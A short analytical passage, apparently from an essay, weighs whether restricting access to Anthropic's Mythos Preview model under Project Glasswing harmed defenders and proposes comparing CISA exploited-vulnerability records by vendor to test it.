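The evidence that restricting access to the model harmed defenders is weak, since the published figures don't separate victims who had access from those who didn't. Most of the confirmed PHP break-ins in October came through firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner. This complicates the claim, because the company's access to the model didn't protect its customers from a flaw in a shared component.

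Researchers could test these views better with existing data. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities gives each one's vendor and the date it was added, and Anthropic has named Glasswing's launch partners. Comparing each vendor with its own record from earlier years would show whether attacks on the partners' products grew more slowly than attacks on other vendors' products. Researchers would need to separate zero-days from N-days, because scanning with Mythos Preview can remove a zero-day before an attacker finds it but doesn't ensure that customers install a fix. They would also have to wait some months, because victims often discover break-ins long after they happen.
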